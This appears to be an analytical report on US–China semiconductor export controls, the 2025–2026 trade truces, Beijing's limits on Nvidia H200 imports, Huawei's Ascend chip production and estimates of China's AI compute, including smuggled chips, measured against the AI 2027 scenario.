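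Liu (2025) reported for CNN, in *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*, that the change could have affected tens of thousands of companies, including subsidiaries of Huawei and the memory-chip maker YMTC. It added little to the controls on AI chips, which already covered companies with Chinese parents. It would have had a larger effect on other goods that a listed company could buy through a subsidiary, such as factory equipment.

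Trump answered China's October rules by threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November. He and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). China also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

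Both governments had mainly given up measures that were only weeks old. The US controls on advanced chips stayed in force, and so did China's general licence requirements. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China had suspended only restrictions aimed specifically at the United States, and that its ban on exports for US military purposes remained in place.

China was also slow to approve exports under the licences it kept. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, noted that more than a year after Busan, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said China had learned to keep its promises "step by step" instead of all at once. Holding back some of what it had promised gave Beijing leverage if Washington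 became tougher.

### When the year ran out

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced in late September that the two countries would extend the truce by two months, but exporters had to wait until 5 November for BIS to issue the extension, and BIS published it on the 9th. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) found no substantive reason in the notice. BIS had not considered the public's comments on the rule and did not say whether it would change the rule.

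China extended its side of the exchange on about the same schedule. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported the rare-earth extension on 9 November. Two weeks later, China's Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of the ban on the other minerals.

| Measure | Date on which it changes unless governments act |
|---|---|
| US–China trade truce | Ends 10 January 2027 |
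| US suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Ends 10 January 2027 |
| China's suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban | Ends 27 January 2027 |
| Transition period for data centers under the remote-access rule | Ends 17 February 2027 |

Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) pointed out that the Affiliates Rule would return automatically because BIS had suspended it without withdrawing or revising it. The rule's date now depends on trade talks, so a company cannot use how dangerous the subsidiaries are to predict whether the rule will apply.

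### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The first two meetings led to new bodies for discussing trade and investment, a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, and a promise of better communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither meeting settled the dispute over chips. MercoPress' *Trump and Xi end the state visit with the trade truce extended* (2026) reported that the September visit ended without progress on chip restrictions, rare earths or Taiwan, and that negotiators had agreed before the leaders met to extend the trade truce.

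On 25 September, after that visit, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The US government had begun to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name need not refer to machines far more capable than people. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, for example, applies the term to ordinary AI chips and servers.

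The dialogue had produced little by the time of the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times reported that the two governments had agreed in principle to explore a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, but that it was unclear what this would cover or how it would work. The arrangement would not limit chips or model training.

The leaders met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The remote-access rule took effect the same day. In its account of the talks, China called for keeping AI under human control but did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they had adopted in May, but China's Foreign Ministry gave no details or timetable. AsiaOne reported that the governments expected to leave any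 further extension of the truce to a fourth meeting, in Miami in December.

### China's threat of countermeasures

The Chinese government objected to the remote-access rule before the leaders met. On 17 November its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of departing from "the important consensus" between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Commerce Ministry did not say in its statement which agreement the rule broke, and neither did the Foreign Ministry in a similar complaint.

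A week after the threat, the Commerce Ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban. The suspension was about to expire, so the ministry could easily have retaliated by letting the ban return. It evidently preferred to keep the truce going until Miami.

On 30 November China announced a different set of controls, requiring licences from 29 December to export certain advanced legged robots, their joints and related software. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called this a tit-for-tat response to July's US restrictions on foreign robots, not to the chip rule. Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, so the licences could eventually give China leverage, as the rare-earth licences do. But the controls apply to buyers everywhere, and Chinese robot makers would lose sales too. The Business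 Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) reported that Unitree, one of the largest, earned more than 40% of its revenue overseas.

To put pressure on China before the Miami meeting, the US government announced plans in late November for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double the rate if trade talks collapsed. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* noted that 20% was consistent with what China had already agreed to, so the threat was the possible doubling. On 30 November, three US departments and agencies also issued an advisory warning American companies about the risks of operating in China and accusing Beijing of having "weaponised its control of rare earth supplies".

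### Taiwan

In AI 2027, a blockade or invasion of Taiwan would be meant to cut American companies off from the island's chips. China's military pressure on Taiwan began long before the AI race and continued during it. The Chinese military finished a two-day exercise around Taiwan on 2 April 2025, the day before the scenario appeared. In late December 2025, shortly after Washington approved about $11 billion of arms sales to Taiwan, it practiced blockading the island's main ports in another exercise, Justice Mission 2025. China's military described that exercise as a warning to supporters of Taiwanese independence and to outside powers, and did not mention chips.

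Chipmaking began to move from Taiwan to the United States, but slowly. In March 2025, TSMC announced that it would spend a further $100 billion on factories and other facilities in Arizona. In October 2025, Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer made at TSMC's Arizona plant. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, so the plant alone could not have replaced Taiwan's supply during a blockade. Each production step that moves to Arizona reduces how much AI hardware China could deny the United States by acting against Taiwan, but it also gives Washington less reason to defend the island.

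One of Xi's main demands in Shenzhen concerned Taiwan. He urged Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on the island or risk setbacks in relations, according to AsiaOne, which attributed the demand to China's claim that Taiwan is Chinese territory. Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua and Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). American officials have used that wording for decades, but Beijing has wanted them to say that they "oppose" independence, which would be a larger concession.

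None of this ties Chinese action on Taiwan to AI chips. For mid-2026, however, AI 2027 predicts only that Party members discuss the connection privately, and Chinese leaders could have done so without public statements showing it. The scenario's first visible military moves come in February 2027.

### Trade concession or security policy?

Much of the record fits the view that chip controls had become something to trade. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that letting Nvidia sell the H20 again was part of the negotiations over rare-earth magnets. Three months later, the US government gave up the Affiliates Rule in Busan, although Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had said it would close loopholes that undermined national security. In November 2026, Trump postponed some tougher chip limits and told reporters that he did not want to "insult China" just before arriving, according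 to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He also suggested that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them.

Trump did not trade away the ban on the most advanced chips, even when China's rare-earth restrictions were most threatening. The concessions involved the H20, a weakened chip, and the Affiliates Rule, which mostly concerned other goods.

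The remote-access rule is the best evidence for the opposite view, that security concerns were regaining influence over policy. It restricted the most important source of advanced chips that Chinese companies had left, and the government issued it on the day Trump left for Asia, at some risk to the truce. Bessent, who announced the truce extension, was also pushing for tighter controls. His department helped write the rule, and he had complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips.

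Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, gave a less strategic explanation, attributing the rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, according to VOA. Huang had come under scrutiny for his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who once ran Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The timing supports Doshi's explanation, because officials had known about the problem for well over a year, but the rule came within days of the scandal. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had asked Nvidia for records in May 2025.

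BIS had also extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule only a week before it issued the remote-access rule. A government that put security first would have had little reason to do both. Trade bargaining explains more of what happened between July 2025 and early November 2026 than security does, although the remote-access rule did tighten controls, and a domestic scandal probably hastened it. That rule could still become a concession, because BIS will be deciding on licences for existing data centers around the time the truce expires.

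In AI 2027, AI ranks only fifth among the administration's priorities until February 2027, when it rises to second. This is consistent with a president who cares more about soybeans and magnets than about chips. But the scenario's export controls stay in place through 2026 with no pressure from China to relax them, whereas the US loosened and tightened the real ones partly because Beijing could threaten American factories.

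## Beijing's limits on foreign chips and the output of Chinese ones

AI 2027 assumes that China takes every advanced chip it can get. In the mid-2026 chapter, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Chinese companies smuggling new chips and buying old ones but still finding supply "a constant headache", largely because of US export controls. From autumn 2025, the Chinese government itself blocked or rationed Nvidia chips that the US had approved for sale, although Chinese companies wanted more of them than Nvidia had in stock.

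### From the H20 to the H200

Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* noted that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. This was because of the US ban. By the autumn, Washington was approving limited H20 exports again, but Chinese regulators had banned companies from buying the chip. IFP reported in late October that they had also banned the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had slowed down for China. AI 2027 had used the H20 as its example of a legal import for the year from mid-2025, and Beijing banned purchases of it a few months into that period.

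After President Trump decided in December to allow sales of the much faster H200, Beijing again had to decide whether to let Chinese companies buy an American chip. Officials held emergency meetings within days. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set number of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output as Chinese demand surges* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and what for.

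By the end of December, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian account of a Reuters report. Nvidia hoped to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February, but a source quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) said the plan depended on government approval.

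In January 2026, the month in which BIS wrote the H200 policy into its rules, Chinese customs officers were told to block the chip, according to the newsletter AI Central. The Chinese government also told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, while the American licence terms required H200s to stay in China, so a company could not obey both. IFP noted that in mid-March Jensen Huang said China had given its approval and Nvidia would restart H200 production for Chinese customers. In April, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had still earned nothing from these sales.

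Over the summer Beijing moved from a near-total block to rationing. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference, the government wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

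### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

The United States had approved sales of up to 75,000 chips each to ten Chinese buyers. In November 2026, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report that CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. One unnamed person gave the delivery figure, and two gave the stockpile figure. Small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries.

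Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, far too little to pay for the chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia had priced the H200 at about $27,000 for Chinese customers, according to ServerNews, so the sales covered at most 89,000 H200s, and fewer if they included other Hopper products. That total is much closer to the deliveries, since eight or nine companies receiving 10,000 chips each would account for all of it.

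Neither CNA nor The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* names the owner of the stockpile. Chinese companies probably have not bought most of it, because Nvidia would have reported far more revenue from China, and that revenue was close to zero until the autumn. Nvidia is the most likely owner. Of the 700,000 chips it had in stock at the end of 2025, 100,000 were combined with a general-purpose processor, which leaves 600,000 ordinary H200s, matching the size of the stockpile. The match could be a coincidence, because Nvidia has made and sold H200s since then. Distributors or server makers could also own some of the chips if Nvidia recorded those sales under another country.

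Counted as one H100e each, the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Leaving them there was expensive for Chinese companies, because by the end of October mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier.

Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, thought the company wanted to reassure American regulators after the scandal over Huang, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University pointed out that China had largely refused deliveries even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Both can be true, but only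 China's refusals explain the stockpile.

Chinese companies meanwhile looked for weaker chips that both governments might accept. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The cards are slow enough to comply with US export rules, but it is unclear whether Beijing will allow the imports, since it banned a similar card in 2025.

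### Why Beijing held back

Chris McGuire, who wrote CFR's study of Huawei's output to argue for keeping the export controls, called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". He reasoned that Chinese companies were so short of computing power that any American chip would have helped, so the government must have been holding out for better ones. He thought it much less likely that officials did not understand how large the shortage was.

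That explanation fits the H20 well but the H200 less well. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, yet Beijing still kept it out for most of 2026. The government could have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but Trump had repeatedly refused to sell those.

Industrial policy explains more of the pattern. Chinese officials proposed tying purchases of H200s to purchases of Chinese chips. They made exceptions for training, where Chinese chips do worst, but kept most inference work for Huawei and its Chinese competitors, since H200s used for inference would have taken sales from them. CNA's report likewise attributes the restrictions to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on US technology.

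Security was another reason for caution. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "back doors" that would let outsiders control or disable it, and Nvidia denied that it did. The H200 is open to the same suspicion, because each chip must pass through the United States for inspection before going to China. Bills in Congress to require location tracking probably added to Beijing's concern. But Beijing allowed major companies to train their models on H200s, so it probably did not consider the chips compromised.

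### How Huawei makes an Ascend chip

Keeping Nvidia out made Chinese companies depend on what Chinese factories could produce. Huawei designs the Ascend chips but relies on other companies for most of the parts. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The dies and memory sit side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires connecting them. Huawei needs enough dies, enough memory and a factory that can assemble them without breaking too many.

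SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes logic dies on a 7-nanometer-class process. The most advanced factories print their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes and cannot sell to China. SMIC uses the previous generation of machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines than one exposure allows, which takes longer and adds errors. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. JP Morgan estimated that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three months on similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware.

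Yield, the share of dies that work, falls sharply as dies get larger. If defects fall on a wafer at random with density D, a die of area A has a probability of e^(−DA) of having none. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimeter die, close to the largest possible, would have a yield of only 12%.

This probably explains Huawei's odd choice of smaller dies for its next chip. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the smaller die would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, and SMIC would get more than three times as many good dies from each wafer. SMIC does not publish its yields, so these numbers only illustrate the advantage.

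**Dies from TSMC.** Huawei could at first get dies from TSMC instead of relying on SMIC. It used a front company, Sophgo, to buy about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers from TSMC in 2024, in violation of US export controls. Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in all, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry. SemiAnalysis considered these dies the main reason Huawei could make so many chips in 2024 and 2025. Each 910C uses two dies, so they were enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity to replace the TSMC dies as they ran out, and memory to become the main limit on production.

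Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has only begun to make HBM in quantity and is about two generations behind the best. At the end of 2025 it was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM, and SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

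Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production for 2026 by working out how many chips each source of memory could supply.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile, including some that smuggling in 2025 freed up |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC |
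| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total is 1.5 million, but Chinese-made HBM supports only 16% of it. The figure for smuggled memory is speculative, because Epoch AI inferred it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

Half of the year's chips do not use standard high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei announced that it had developed its own HBM, but Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR's memory qualifies, partly because it is too far from the logic dies in a picture said to show the chip. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei intends it for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's prompt. That stage needs a lot of calculation for each piece of data the chip fetches. Writing the answer requires the chip to fetch the model's parameters repeatedly, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

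### Did Huawei make two million 910Cs?

AI 2027 predicted that China would add 2 million 910Cs in the year from mid-2025, but China added far fewer. Epoch AI counts about 610,000 from late 2024 through 2025 and expects 430,000 in 2026. Even if none failed in assembly, 2 million 910Cs would need 4 million logic dies and 16 million stacks of HBM, eight per chip. China's whole stockpile was 13 million stacks, and Huawei had already used part of its share by mid-2025.

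Huawei's other Ascend chips make up some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025, close to the 812,000 that IDC counted. If production was steady within each year, Huawei would have made 1.15 million between mid-2025 and mid-2026, a little over half of AI 2027's number.

AI 2027's estimate of the chips' total computing power was much closer, because it also underestimated the power of each chip. It valued a 910C at 0.4 H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips to provide 880,000 H100e in 2026. About 540,000 of that comes from the 950s, at half an H100 each, and the rest works out to about 0.8 H100e for each 910C. Half of the 2026 output is 440,000 H100e, and the 400,000 chips from late 2025 add at most 320,000. The total is therefore at most 760,000 H100e, compared with the 800,000 that AI 2027 predicted.

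The 0.8 figure is theoretical. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, which would lower the year's total to about 640,000. But AI 2027's footnote counts only Huawei, and Epoch AI assumes that other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, make about a fifth of the country's AI computing power. Including them raises the total to between 800,000 and 950,000. AI 2027's forecast that Chinese chip designers would add 800,000 H100e of computing power was therefore accurate or a little low.

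That is small next to American production.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Under 4%, at most 6% | Nvidia's output |
| CFR, middle case | Under 3% | Nvidia's output |
| CFR, high case | 4 to 5% | Nvidia's output |
| IFP | 1 to 2% | All US output |

Most of these sources have taken a side on export controls. McGuire wants the controls to stay. IFP's estimate appears in David Feith's paper for the Hudson Institute, which also supports strict controls. Evidence that Huawei is weak helps the case for strict controls because it suggests that they work. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and does not campaign on chip exports, though it agrees that the controls have held Huawei back. Nvidia and Huawei both benefit if Washington believes that Huawei is catching up. A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome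 the US restrictions.

Officials who defended the controls underestimated Huawei in 2025. That June, the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of what Huawei alone apparently produced. McGuire's middle case of 400,000 was also too low. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, the same number as in Epoch AI's model. Even if each were as fast as an H100, they would equal less than 7% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

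### Three years behind, or four

AI 2027 put Chinese-made chips about three years behind the US-Taiwanese frontier in mid-2026. The 910C came close to an H100 on paper in 2025, three years after the H100 began shipping, which fits that estimate. But the 910C often contained dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so it is poor evidence of what China can make.

The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, is slower than the chip it replaces. It performs 8-bit calculations at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which was released four years earlier. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia and will remain so until at least 2030. It expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend that comes close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. AI 2027's estimate of a three-year lag was therefore too generous to China by up to a year.

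Measured by speed instead of years, the gap is growing. Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's 950 in 4-bit calculations, and both CFR and Epoch AI expect the ratio to be about 17 in 2027. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. The 950DT has half the bandwidth of a B300, and if it costs half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar. This makes Huawei more competitive at running models than at training them.

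Because of software, Chinese chips trail Nvidia's by more in training than their specifications suggest. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Beijing's decision to allow Nvidia's H200s for training and favor Chinese chips for inference is consistent with this gap.

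### CloudMatrix 384 and Atlas 950

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Large models do not fit on one chip, so many chips divide the work and constantly exchange results. Nvidia's standard Blackwell system links 72 chips in one rack so that any chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in April 2025, links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks.

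At 0.8 H100e per chip, Huawei's CloudMatrix has about 300 H100e of computing power. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200s has 180, using Dean's figure of 2.5 per chip. Huawei's system is therefore almost 1.7 times as powerful, but it uses more than five times as many chips, and each chip can send data to the others at less than half the speed of Nvidia's.

The Atlas 950, which Huawei planned to ship in the last quarter of 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950s. It would have about 4,100 H100e, equivalent to 23 of the Nvidia racks. At this size, Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed connection to every other. It joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the whole system. Data moving between groups uses shared links that can become congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how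 fast distant chips can communicate.

Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. Each piece of text goes to only a few of the model's many parts, and spreading those parts over thousands of chips lets each chip hold less. The chips exchange frequent but tiny messages, so slower links matter less.

Huawei is limited more by how many systems it can build than by their design. If it put every 950DT chip that Epoch AI expects in 2026 into Atlas 950 systems, it would have 39 of those systems. McGuire calculated that even on his high assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger ones by 2027, while Nvidia made almost 300,000 racks. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

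### Did AI 2027 neglect Chinese chipmaking?

Huawei announced CloudMatrix a week after AI 2027 appeared, and some readers took it as evidence that the scenario had ignored Chinese chip production. The scenario did account for it, but not prominently. Dean models the world's chip supply from TSMC's wafers and packaging and SK Hynix's memory, because TSMC has about 90% of its market and SK Hynix about 60%, and he expected the rest to follow similar trends. He discusses SMIC only in the next section, on who owns the chips, where he says that it will increase production but remain years behind in efficiency. The scenario mentions the 2 million 910Cs only in a footnote.

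The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* answered that its estimate for China already included the Huawei chips with TSMC dies. It also calculated that CloudMatrix needs about twice the logic and memory area of Nvidia's system to match its performance, even with dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and that it might need still more area with Chinese parts. The 950's performance, at least, has since supported that expectation.

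The omission barely affects the world total, since Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. It could have greatly affected China's own total, but the footnote's figure of 800,000 H100e turned out to be about right. AI 2027 did not predict that Beijing would be willing to go without foreign chips to help its own industry.

### State money and the years after 2027

The Chinese government has paid for much of the country's chip industry, mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, and has bought stakes in SMIC, CXMT and many of their suppliers. The three rounds total roughly $100 billion, less than Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Local governments also offer subsidies. In 2025 some of them cut electricity prices by up to half for data centers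 that used Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work.

Limits on imports also work as a subsidy, because they send Chinese companies' money to domestic suppliers. According to ServerNews, ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed it, which is more than a quarter of the Big Fund's latest round. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reported that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, based on orders it already had for the 950PR.

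More money will help most with the supply of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese factories can provide to Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. China can also build factories more easily than it can equip them. Huawei is adding two dedicated plants, though it is unclear who owns them, and SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometer capacity in 2026. But no Chinese factory can buy extreme-ultraviolet machines at any price. As memory becomes less scarce, the weaker performance of each chip will limit Huawei more.

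Huawei is responding by stacking two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. China can still import most of the machines for bonding the layers. Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first because small dies waste less silicon and produce less heat. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack logic made on a much finer process.

Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory fits the AI Futures Project's forecast of significant Chinese production in the early 2030s. In that case, Huawei would produce chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, about as much computing power as Dean thought the whole world would have at the end of 2025. But Nvidia would have made about seven times as much in 2028.

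## How much AI compute China has

Nobody publishes a full count of the AI chips in China. Researchers estimate the total by adding up the chips that Chinese companies bought legally, those smuggled in and those made in China. Some also count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Company accounts give a fairly good idea of legal purchases and domestic production. Estimates of smuggling and renting rely on court cases, press reports and assumptions about how much those sources miss.

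According to the estimates, about 2M H100e were in China at the end of 2025, around 10% of the world's AI compute. AI 2027 predicted 3M and 12% for mid-2026.

### Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimated that the Chinese share of the world's AI computing power was just over 5% at the end of 2025 and had been falling. This share does not include smuggled or rented chips. Google alone owned about 25%, or 5 million H100 equivalents, and the five largest American owners together had more than 70%.

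Epoch AI estimates these shares from chip sellers' accounts. It combines Nvidia's reported revenue with chip prices reported by analysts and journalists to estimate how many chips Nvidia sold. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, China's share includes every chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20 and the H800, and 10 to 20% of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the October 2022 controls. It also includes all of Huawei's Ascends, because there is no evidence of large sales elsewhere. Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 total about 400,000 H100e.

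An H100e means nearly the same thing here as in AI 2027. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second, while Dean compares their TPP. The results rarely differ much, because a chip can usually perform twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

H20s make up about half of the computing power that China imported legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by Aqib Zakaria for a newsletter about Chinese technology, counts 1.5M of them, equal to 224,000 H100e. That is 0.15 H100e per chip, while AI 2027 assumed 0.25 for an average legal import. This measure understates the H20's usefulness for running finished models, a task at which ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100.

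Epoch AI tracks only the largest chip designers, so its figure leaves out Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and other smaller Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that their chips total about 200,000 H100e. Both counts include chips that have worn out, and both use specifications on paper, which overstate Chinese chips' actual performance.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records two later changes to the data. On April 15, Epoch AI corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had made the world total about 1M H100e, or 5%, too high. The correction lowered the total to about 20M and raised China's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point. On April 30, Epoch AI added smuggled chips as a separate category.

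### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China and combined them. One was based on chips leaving the legal supply chain, and the other on sales to buyers in China.

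For its supply-side estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it by much more to allow for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI guesses that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of the diverted compute, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

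Epoch AI also made an estimate from the buyers' end by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Press reports suggested that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then added about a fifth for chips obtained without a dealer, and got 700,000 H100e. The two results are close, but their intervals are so wide that they would probably have overlapped even if one method were badly wrong.

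Two of the dozen documented cases account for almost 90% of the 282,000 H100e, and both were still allegations when Epoch AI made its estimate. One is the alleged scheme by employees of the American server maker Supermicro, and the other is the chips missing from the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounted both cases because they were unproven, and allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

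Other researchers have reached lower figures. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. ChinaTalk used that number for 2024, added its own estimate for 2025 and got a total of 452,000 H100e. These estimates are not independent, since Epoch AI also modeled its dealer estimate on the CNAS work.

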